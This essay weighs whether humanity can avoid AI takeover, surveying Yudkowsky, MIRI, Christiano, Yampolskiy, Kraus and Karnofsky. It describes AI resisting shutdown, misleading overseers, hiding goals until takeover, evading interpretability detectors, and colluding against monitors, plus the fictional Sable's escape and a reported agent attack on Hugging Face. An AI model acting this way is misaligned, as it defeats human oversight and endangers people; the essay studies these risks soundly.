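# Whether humanity has a winnable position in the development of advanced AI

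## What it means for humanity to have a winnable position

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, and then superintelligence, which would greatly exceed humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers think this could end in human extinction, or in people permanently losing control over what happens to them. Others think the danger is manageable or exaggerated. Humanity has a winnable position if at least one course of action that real governments and companies could still take has a substantial chance of avoiding both extinction and permanent loss of control.

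Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it could do otherwise. A system that behaves well only while someone is watching isn't aligned. People fear that unaligned systems could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain lasting control over humanity's future, with or without killing people. A takeover wouldn't require hostility toward people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so almost any capable system has some reason to resist shutdown, mislead its overseers, or acquire money and computers that nobody gave it. In a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in such ways and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. He prefers "loss of control" to "takeover" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated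 grab. Many AIs with different aims could instead fight and trade among themselves, and with people, and still end up holding all the power.

The companies at the frontier include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, also count Meta, Alibaba and the start-up Safe Superintelligence among those aiming explicitly at superintelligence. The usual yardstick for their progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in expert human time, at which it should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, brought METR's measurements up to date in November. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish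 a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the results, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI also speeds up the making of AI. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores there had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

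These figures are less certain than they look. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), every variation moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on 35% of internal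 research tasks of four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March, which is still far short of handling a week's work. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that the famous charts mislead, and he thinks the gap is widening. He has a point about the current level of ability, but the success rate at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months.

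### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "we can still win" may mean that some course of action would succeed, that humanity is likely to take such a course, or that things will go well by default. In a lot of arguments about AI risk, one person denies that things will go well by default and another takes that to mean all is lost.

If things go well by default, then some course of action succeeds, namely carrying on as at present. If humanity is likely to take a winning course, then a winning course exists. But a winning course could exist even if things would go badly by default and humanity were unlikely to take it. The claim that some course would succeed is therefore the easiest to defend, and it is hard to deny because doing so requires showing that every available option fails.

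*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a worldwide halt the only acceptable mitigation for the risks of misalignment and takeover. This position is deeply pessimistic about the default outcome but holds that a way out exists, and it leaves open whether governments will ever sign. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it in 2027. His next sentence is that "we need more time", and he treats a collective slowdown as a real possibility, so his doubt is about winning on a particular timetable.

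"Default" can mean a world where rivals fail to coordinate, or a very different one where nobody makes any effort at safety. Companies already spend money on alignment because they want products that follow instructions and because they fear incidents. At OpenAI, documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and it grew faster after the company's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Whether this kind of effort could be enough is a serious question, but anyone who thinks so is relying on a lot of work getting done.

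The phrase "open to real actors" is similarly unclear. Several states can choose a treaty together, but none can choose one alone, so a person can believe that a treaty would save everyone and still wonder whether it counts as one of humanity's options. I think most people would accept that it is reasonable to count things that governments could do but probably won't, and to exclude things that no government could carry out if it tried.

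### Survival, control and a good future

People also disagree about what would count as winning. The lowest standard is that humans don't go extinct. A higher one is that humans stay in control, meaning that people, collectively or through their institutions, can still steer what happens and correct mistakes. The highest is that life goes well for people in general.

Humanity could survive but lose control to AIs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* distinguishes AIs that permanently disempower humanity from AIs that kill it, though it regards extinction as a plausible consequence of disempowerment. The AIs might kill people on purpose, to stop them from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. A winnable position, as defined above, requires avoiding permanent disempowerment as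 well as extinction.

If winning means only solving the alignment problem and keeping humans in control, it doesn't require a good future. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, lists three severe risks that a strategy has to address: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and AI-enabled power in the hands of a small group. A dictator whose superintelligence obeys him perfectly has solved alignment and kept a human in control, but by the standard of a good future this is a disaster, possibly a permanent one.

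Carlsmith uses similar vocabulary but sorts outcomes differently. He asks whether people achieve Safety, which means avoiding loss of control, and Benefits, which means gaining access to most of what superintelligence could do for them. He calls achieving both "victory", and Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure". A permanent ban on superintelligence that was never broken would therefore meet the standards of survival and control, but he would call it a victory only if people got most of the benefits some other way, such as from narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. The dictator's world would count as a victory, because Benefits requires only that some humans could use the technology well if they chose.

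Suppose people voluntarily hand control of companies, courts and armies to AIs, and the AIs never go rogue. Carlsmith doesn't count this as loss of control. Someone who insists on continued human control might well count it as a defeat, at least once people could no longer take the power back. Evidence about AI won't settle that disagreement, because it depends on whether human control matters for its own sake or only as a safeguard.

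### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis, a research group, borrows the military term "theory of victory" for a complete strategy, meaning an end state and a path that leads there. The end state must provide what the group calls existential security, in which the existential risk from AI is negligible and stays so for good, or at least until people have had time to work out what future they want. It must also keep options open, so that people don't lock themselves into a mediocre world just because it was the first safe one they reached. The path must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major company to voluntarily stop at once. It must also consist of actions someone can take, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier that halts AI for good doesn't qualify, though such a barrier would be very welcome.

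The risk of existential catastrophe has to become negligible, unlike the risks societies routinely live with, because such a catastrophe only has to happen once. If the chance each year stays at h, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. Convergence Analysis suggests an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years. That is surprisingly lax for a group that wants negligible risk, since an expected thousand years corresponds to 0.1% a year, or nearly 10% over a century. Risk that keeps falling helps much more. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 2%.

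A plan that only delays the danger doesn't improve humanity's odds of eventually getting through it. If a ten-year halt worked perfectly, everyone on Earth would gain ten years of life, which is a great deal, but in the eleventh year developers would resume with the same methods, the same rivals and the same incentive to hurry. To count as a theory of victory, the plan must also explain what people do with the decade and why they are safer at the end of it. If the halt is permanent, it is the end state, and the plan must explain how people keep it up. A recent scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, at least includes both a delay and a use for it. In the scenario, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway AI development, and superintelligence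 arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely.

Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate theories without choosing among them. An indefinite moratorium would need more international coordination than the world has ever managed. An "AI leviathan" (one well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with it) could enforce limits on everyone else, but only if its builders had already solved the control problem. A mistake in its design might be impossible to undo. Under defensive acceleration, governments would speed up protective technology so that it stays ahead of dangerous technology, against the commercial incentives of the companies doing most of the work. The group expects a robust theory to include a different path for each way the facts might turn out.

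Carlsmith sets a lower bar, because demanding permanent security seems to him like trying to "grip too hard". He would count the alignment problem as solved once people have safe access to the main benefits of a superintelligence, even if the following decades are still dangerous, because they would then have superintelligent help with whatever comes next. That seems right, since nobody in 2026 can plan in detail for problems that far more capable minds will face later. But the help has to arrive before someone more reckless builds an uncontrolled system, and Carlsmith grants that his kind of solution is not enough on its own under heavy competition.

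### Splitting the odds

Since so much hangs on coordination, it helps to give it its own place in the arithmetic. Let coordination mean that the main developers and their governments agree to stop or slow the most dangerous work, and keep to it. Then the chance of winning is

P(win) = P(coordination) × P(win given coordination) + P(no coordination) × P(win given no coordination).

The formula holds whatever one believes about AI, and those beliefs determine the three numbers that go into it. The figures below, for three hypothetical people, are invented for illustration.

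| Invented person | P(coordination) | P(win given coordination) | P(win given no coordination) | P(win) | Gain from no coordination to certain coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical pessimist | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 | about 4% | 4 points |
| Political pessimist | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | about 9% | 75 points |
| Optimist | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 82% | 10 points |

For the technical pessimist the sum is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.042. For the political pessimist it is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875, and for the optimist 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82.

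The two pessimists give similarly low odds, 4% and 9%, but disagree about nearly everything that bears on action. The technical pessimist expects governments to cooperate but thinks it will hardly matter, because nobody will know how to align a superintelligence even with time to try. The political pessimist thinks the problem is quite solvable if the world slows down, but doesn't expect it to. How much coordination improves the odds is the chance of success with it minus the chance without it, which is 0.05 − 0.01 for the technical pessimist and 0.80 − 0.05 for the political pessimist. A campaign that raised the probability of coordination by ten percentage points would therefore add 0.4 points to the technical pessimist's odds and 7.5 to the political pessimist's. It would add a full point to the optimist's odds, so she has more reason to support it than the technical pessimist does.

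The table also connects to the question of whether the position is winnable. By the political pessimist's numbers it is, provided that coordination really is something governments could choose, and his 9% reflects what he expects them to do. By the technical pessimist's numbers it isn't, or not in any way the formula captures, because even the better branch offers only one chance in twenty. (She may still want the treaty. Going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by five, and she might have nothing better to try.)

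The gain column may not show the effect of coordinating alone. Governments might sign a treaty only after a frightening accident, or only once alignment had proved visibly hard, so worlds with a treaty would differ from worlds without one in other ways too. A failed attempt to coordinate can also change the chance of winning without coordination. It can lower that chance by wasting time or damaging trust, or raise it by leaving behind inspectors and habits of talking. Anyone filling in the numbers also has to use the same standard of winning throughout, because a halt backed by harsh global policing might do very well if winning means survival and much worse if it means a good future.

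Coordination comes in degrees. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers five levels of political will, with estimates of takeover risk ranging from 7% with strong international cooperation to 75% with almost no effort. The levels in between include one where the US government secures one to three years for safety work and one where a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for it. Neither requires a treaty, and a two-branch formula would have to count both as "no coordination".

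## The case that humanity would lose even if it coordinated

Someone can expect governments to cooperate and still expect disaster, as the technical pessimist in the table above does. The best-known argument for this kind of pessimism is "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It lists 43 points, many of which overlap, and Yudkowsky himself describes it as poorly organized.

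Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one hugely important task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't require it to have perfect values or a proof of safety. He claims that developers using present methods are not on course to achieve even that.

### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Engineers usually learn from failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the next design is better. Yudkowsky thinks this stops working once an AI system could overpower humanity if it tried. In his view, developers can learn from any number of mistakes with weaker systems, but the first system that capable must already be aligned, because if it has the wrong goals, everyone dies and nobody is left to fix the design. He calls building that system the "first critical try".

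Everything developers know about aligning a dangerous system must come from safe ones. They train a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They can't teach it not to kill its operators by letting it do so repeatedly and giving it a low score each time. They have to train good behavior in safe conditions and hope that it carries over to conditions where the model has new abilities and options. Some problems may not show up until then. In particular, tests on a model with no real chance of taking over can't show what it would do with one. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to AI as an extinction threat, compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, where they know you are watching, to learn whether they would abuse real power.

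Good behavior might still carry over to new conditions if training gave the model the right goal. (Here, having a goal means consistently finding ways to reach an outcome, as the chess program Stockfish keeps finding moves that lead to a win whatever its opponent does. It needn't involve feelings.) Yudkowsky doubts that training does this, because it acts on a model's behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored only passing on genes, yet it produced people who care about many other things and eventually invented contraception. He adds that failed predictions correct a model's false beliefs, while nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal. So he expects abilities to carry over to new conditions better than alignment does.

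Developers could aim instead for a model that lets people correct it or switch it off. But such a model would have to lack the usual incentive to resist shutdown, and MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without also seeking it.

Even if people kept the decisions for themselves and used the AI only for advice, they couldn't check the most valuable advice. If an engineer can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI isn't much better than she is in that field. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics that nobody knew then. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, offers limited help. If developers train a model until their detector stops finding dangerous thoughts,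 they reward it partly for having none and partly for having ones that the detector misses.

Yudkowsky argues that if a careful company refuses to build anything dangerous, someone else will, and the company's safe product won't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. The leader would therefore need a "pivotal act", a use of AI drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is using AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. An AI that could do this could also kill everyone, so building it would itself be the first critical try.

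### A textbook from the future

Yudkowsky thinks an aligned superintelligence is possible, and that people could probably build one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the activation function, which determines how strongly each artificial neuron in a neural network responds to its input. For decades most researchers used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Training sends correction signals backward through the network and multiplies them by that slope at each layer, so in a deep network they can shrink to almost nothing. A later replacement, max(0, x), has a slope of 1 for every positive input and largely avoids the problem. The function is very simple, yet the field took decades to adopt it. The ideas that would make alignment work might be equally simple,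 but Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to find them in time without being able to fail first.

### What an agreement would change

In this argument, there is a deadline because rivals might build dangerous AI. If every country and company kept to an agreement not to build it, nobody would need a pivotal act, and it would be fine to stop at weak, safe systems. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave this possibility little weight. He argued that as chips and algorithms improve, weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI, so restraint by the powerful only delays the problem unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide.

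An agreement to halt AI development wouldn't give anyone a second critical try. The textbook Yudkowsky imagines is written with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and a halt would supply only the years. He thinks that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrible threat by historical standards. Coordination could remove the deadline, which would be a real improvement, but getting it right in a single try would still be a very hard problem.

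With the extra years, developers could also approach the single try more gradually. A company in a race may jump from a harmless system to a far more capable one in a single training run. Developers under no such pressure could raise capability in small steps, repeat their tests at each step, and stop when something surprised them. There would still be a first system with a real chance of taking over, but it would differ less from the last one tested. Developers could also deliberately produce deception and other expected problems in weak models to study them early. Yudkowsky expects this to be hard, since researchers would have to foresee every problem that matters and reproduce each one in a form whose solution still works on stronger models.

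Alternatively, people might agree never to build the dangerous system. Even if every step of the technical argument is right, it gives no reason to expect AI to kill everyone while that agreement holds. To conclude that humanity loses even if it coordinates, one must also assume that people will eventually build the system anyway, or that going without it counts as losing.

### Claims that control is impossible in principle

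Some writers think that even the textbook couldn't exist. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can ever fully control advanced AI. If he is right, no amount of research would make the critical try safe, and an agreement to halt development would help only if it were permanent.

He concludes that no arrangement would let humanity stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, because people can give stupid or malicious orders, and handing control to an AI would leave them at its mercy. For example, a self-driving car that obeyed orders literally would stop in the middle of the highway if its passenger said "stop". If the car instead drove to the gym unasked because it judged that the passenger needed exercise, it might be right, but the passenger would no longer be in charge.

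*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs, premise by premise, a version of the argument that Yampolskiy gave in an interview. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more while it modified itself and encountered hostile people. Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and an error that caused extinction could not be corrected afterward.

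This demands more than survival requires, since most bugs don't kill everyone. Suppose an AI passes through a series of versions, and let hₖ be the chance that version k causes a catastrophe if the earlier ones didn't. The chance of never having a catastrophe is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

As long as no single version is certain to fail, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite, and it is always at least 1 minus that sum. So the versions can be imperfect, provided their risks start low and shrink fast enough, like the halving yearly risk in the previous section. That might happen if each version were better than the last at checking its successor. An impossibility proof would have to rule this out.

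Years earlier, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described what a proof of impossibility would have to show. One version would show that an AI can't rewrite itself many times while keeping a knowably stable decision system and a low cumulative chance of failure. Another would show that programmers can't reliably tie an AI's decisions to the consequences they intend while its model of the world keeps changing. Either proof would have to cover every possible design, because a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy notes that earlier writers who call the problem unsolvable lack rigor, and fairly complains that nobody has proved it solvable either. But the lack of a proof that the problem is solvable is only weak evidence that it is unsolvable.

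One argument in his collection is labeled a "theorem". According to it, someone could take an AI program with proven safety features, remove them, and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. An unsafe alternative would then exist, so the "global control problem" would have no solution. Removing the safety features this way would work, but it proves only that one developer's safe design doesn't bind anyone else. That is a problem of agreements and enforcement, so the argument can't establish that humanity would lose even with perfect coordination.

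More recent preprints also offer theorems. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims five barriers to alignment: developers can't find, check, learn or store an aligned system, and training makes the problem worse. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the theory of computation. It argues that any AGI must be computationally universal, so nobody outside it can fully predict or control its behavior. But classic results of this kind concern all programs at once. No single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers can often prove that a particular program stops. Developers need only one system they can trust, and they can choose which one to build. The second paper also concludes that full alignment is impossible, but proposes that many partly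 aligned AIs could keep one another in check.

The writer Forrest Landry has a different argument, based on the physical needs of machines. *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (Ellen, 2023) presents it at length. Landry argues that an AI that keeps itself running must replace its own parts, which means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Some parts will happen to affect their surroundings in ways that lead to more parts like them, and these will spread, much as organisms do under natural selection. Machines tolerate and often need conditions that would kill people, so the planet will gradually become fatal to humans. Even a well-intentioned AI couldn't prevent this, because it would have to detect and correct the side effects of its own hardware, and it could only ever track a tiny part of them. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years.

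A commenter objected that an aligned AI in sole charge of the world would notice this danger and steer away from it. Ellen replied that it couldn't steer away, because no control loop can keep up with so many interactions. He concedes that an AI could regulate temperature and pressure locally, but thinks it couldn't control innumerable other conditions. That may be true, but people can survive if only the conditions that matter to human bodies stay within bounds. The essay doesn't show that one of those conditions must turn deadly before a person or an AI could measure it and respond.

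In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen says a complete result would need three things: limits that apply to any method of controlling any AGI, a process that drives AGI toward unsafe conditions and lies beyond those limits, and a contradiction between that process and long-term safety. His essay leaves out the formal reasoning. One reader of *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* asked where the promised logical necessity was, given that the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. The same reader thought it was valuable to consider what machines physically need, but that the claim of proven impossibility only got in the way. That seems fair. The argument also weakens over shorter periods. According to *designing for perpetual control*, the longer safety must last, the more the problem resembles perpetual control. People who needed an AI to stay safe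 for thirty years, while they worked out what to do next, would face a less extreme problem.

### How MIRI came to argue for a halt

In April 2022, two months before "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky called survival unattainable and announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. By 2025 MIRI was arguing that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response", meaning an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, could avert catastrophe. In 2022 Yudkowsky had argued that restraint merely buys time, and had mentioned a complete halt only as the exception. The technical argument had barely changed, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that Yudkowsky's pessimism stayed stable over these years, so the change seems to be more in strategy than in expectations.

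For MIRI, the main benefit of a halt is that nobody tries to build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to survive it. Time for alignment research is secondary, because MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash program would pick out solutions that don't kill everyone. Too few people can tell a good proposal from a bad one, and the program's organizers would have to find them among many others with strong incentives to oversell their ideas. Researchers might need generations to solve the problem. MIRI thinks a ban covering only the United States and a few allies wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, whoever built it.

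Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis is more conditional than the title. As Kraus quotes it, everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. This leaves open the possibility of building it safely with much better methods and knowledge. They compare the task to three kinds of engineering. A defect in a space probe may show itself only after launch. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. A computer system has to withstand an intelligent adversary looking for any weakness, and with a superintelligence the adversary could be the system itself. Engineers have succeeded in all three fields, but often after failures that left people alive to study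 them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a failure with superintelligence would leave no one to learn from it.

### What Christiano accepts and what he disputes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to "AGI Ruin" within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements before 27 disagreements. He accepts that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that no current plan for alignment is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He also accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that training a model to score well doesn't generally make it care about the score or about what its developers wanted.

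He argues that even if the first critical try has to succeed, researchers can learn a lot before it. They already have small models that reproduce alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions that they can't yet answer. They can make progress on all of these by ordinary trial and error. He worries that nothing forces companies to do this work, because they can sell useful products and carry on to AGI with the problem unsolved. He thinks having only one try therefore makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder. If he's right, an agreement would help with the institutional problem, since governments could refuse to let anyone proceed until the research was done.

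Christiano also expects the step from safe to dangerous systems to be smaller than Yudkowsky does, because developers would keep training models as they became more intelligent, rather than training a weak model and then trusting it once it was far more intelligent. He thinks a model that hid its abilities while waiting for an opportunity would lose out during training to one that showed them. This argument addresses hidden abilities better than hidden goals, since a model could do impressive work throughout its training and still be loyal only for as long as it had to be. Christiano grants that a wide range of motives would lead a capable enough model to do well in training.

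He finds the comparison with evolution weak because nobody directed natural selection, and he thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, people would quite likely show those traits across the full current range of human behavior. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the program, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. Yudkowsky's argument is about abilities at that level. But it matters a great deal whether trouble starts just above human level or well past it, because in the second case trustworthy AIs could do much of the remaining work.

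People could use such help only if they can check it. Christiano thinks they can, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to check an answer than to come up with one, and because developers could train AIs to find flaws in other AIs' proposals. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to alignment are right.

This disagreement also affects how much it helps to have several approaches. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have five independent ideas, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Christiano makes a similar point when he says that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that only one has to come true. But if developers can't tell which idea works and have to pick one blindly for the critical try, their chance is still 20%. Yudkowsky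 pictures something closer to the reverse, in which many separate safeguards must all survive the move to dangerous conditions. If ten independent safeguards each had a 90% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survived would be only about 35%.

Christiano expected AI to speed up research before it became catastrophically dangerous, and evidence since 2022 partly supports him. METR estimates that benchmark scores at Anthropic have grown nearly twice as fast since October 2025, which is consistent with his prediction. But those scores measure capability, and models did badly when METR asked them to design AI evaluations, a task closer to safety research. AI may still accelerate the making of dangerous systems well before it can do much for alignment.

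### Kraus and the break between safe and dangerous AI

Kraus, reviewing the book for *Lawfare*, finds that it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

On the second, he points out that intelligence isn't the same as power. In a story in the book, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would make each of these steps harder, and cheap AI models could continuously monitor more capable ones for signs of malice. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, and some of them might help people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the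 agents could collude with one another instead. Even so, with better security and monitoring, an AI would have to be more capable before it could overpower humanity. That would postpone the critical try and let developers gain experience with more capable systems first.

Kraus also finds it implausible that society would fail to notice the danger as it does in the story, where the developer does no real safety testing and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, since people traced it to OpenAI's agents and the company's safety work grew faster afterward. But people noticed and survived this attack, while Yudkowsky's argument is about failures that nobody gets to learn from.

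Kraus's most important doubt is about the line between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the more powerful AI operates "under a different regime", so methods tested on the weaker ones may fail on it. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp divide, unless machine intelligence jumps at some threshold, as human intelligence did when it surpassed that of chimpanzees. Without a jump, each generation of AI could help align the next.

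Gradual progress would help a lot with honest mistakes. If a model misunderstands what people want, a slightly weaker model probably misunderstands it too, in a way that does less damage and that developers can see. Gradual progress would help much less with a model that only pretends to be aligned. Such a model has reason to behave well until a takeover looks likely to succeed, even if its abilities grow gradually, so a long run of good behavior doesn't establish that it is safe. Yudkowsky expects that training against deception in small models would produce superficial fixes that fail in a superintelligence. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance, and that if they learn to prevent it, they will be able to see the other problems and work on them through ordinary research.

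## The case that ordinary effort could be enough

In "Success without dignity" (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues that humanity could survive advanced AI even if people handle the problem badly. The title is a response to Yudkowsky's "death with dignity". Karnofsky puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field devoted to preventing one stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries.

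That number is low for an optimist but well above Yudkowsky's. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, interprets Yudkowsky as putting the chance of takeover above 98%. It accepts that takeover is plausible but argues that his case can't support that much confidence.

Extra work is worth more if the chance of success is 10% than if it is 2%. People in this debate often picture the chance of success as an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at the bottom and steepest in the middle. If the chance of success is p, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 when p is 2% and 0.09 when p is 10%. The same small improvement in how the world handles AI therefore raises the chance of success four to five times as much at 10% as at 2%. Karnofsky thinks humanity isn't on the flat part of the curve, so ordinary improvements in research,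 monitoring and security are worth making even if nobody has a brilliant new idea.

### How muddling through would work

Karnofsky's story starts when companies build AI systems about as capable as skilled humans. He thinks aligning these systems might be easy or extremely hard, depending largely on how accurately developers reward a model during training and what the model learns from those rewards. If a model can score better by fooling its supervisors, training teaches it to fool them. But a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing already has the concept of doing what a supervisor would want, and a little further training might be enough to make it act on that concept. Although it also has the concept of tricking the supervisor, a model with only human-level ability would struggle to do that consistently under regular audits.

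When Karnofsky wrote in 2023, leading models were trained almost entirely by predicting text. Very little of their training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for the results. He found this reassuring, because developers who reward results at the end of a long task can easily reward deception by mistake, but he guessed that it wouldn't last. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to produce models that work for hours without help, so this part of his argument is weaker than it was.

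If alignment at this level takes little effort, most developers will do it, and aligned AIs will greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Here Karnofsky assumes that misalignment is the exception, found mainly in systems from careless or malicious developers. But this numerical advantage depends entirely on alignment having worked, because a company runs a huge number of copies of each model. If its most popular model has a hidden goal, every copy has it, and superior numbers then work against people.

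Next, people put the aligned AIs to work. The AIs might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as models improve. They might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments set up serious standards and monitoring. Or they might find and fix so many security holes that even a very capable AI couldn't break out of its developer's computers. Karnofsky thinks any of these could be decisive, so safety research wouldn't have to keep pace with capability research indefinitely. He admits that the same AIs could speed up capability research too.

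Finally, people and aligned AIs use their head start to align stronger systems and suppress misaligned ones. Karnofsky concedes that methods that work at human level may stop working above it. For example, developers might have two AIs debate a question while a person judges, but judging gets harder as the debaters get cleverer. A more capable model is also more likely to notice when it is being tested.

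Three objections worry him most: AI might leap past human level before anyone has aligned human-level systems, even human-level ability might bring ambitious goals, and attack might be so much easier than defense that a few misaligned AIs could defeat many aligned ones. He gives each less than a 50% chance of being right. If any one of them would be fatal and the three are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is more than 0.5³, or 12.5%, which is close to his own figure. The chance is higher if they tend to be right or wrong together. Someone can therefore think each objection is probably wrong and still put the odds of survival quite low.

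Karnofsky says that most successful human projects look terrible from close up, and he cites the eradication of smallpox as a success against a global threat. Similarly, a bed net full of holes can still prevent malaria. The argument that flawed efforts can succeed is persuasive about honest mistakes, since one flawed safeguard may happen to catch what another misses, but less so about a misaligned AI that studies the safeguards and looks for a way through all of them at once. Its strength therefore depends largely on whether human-level systems would actually be working against their developers.

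### Reading, limiting and checking AI systems

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky explains how developers might avoid relying on appearances. He borrows researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are honest, some only want to please the child, and some want to steal the money. The child has no references to check, and the most skilled con artists may do best in interviews.

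Karnofsky thinks it would help if developers could read an AI's internal states, using what he calls "digital neuroscience", which overlaps with interpretability. A basic version would detect whether a model's statements contradict its internal beliefs, or whether it has a goal that nobody intended. He expected this to succeed if transformative AI was several decades away, and gave it about even odds if there was less than a decade. Developers who could detect a bad goal but not remove it would at least have a warning. Karnofsky shares Yudkowsky's worry about training a model against such a detector, but thinks a model's internals would be considerably harder for it to disguise than its behavior.

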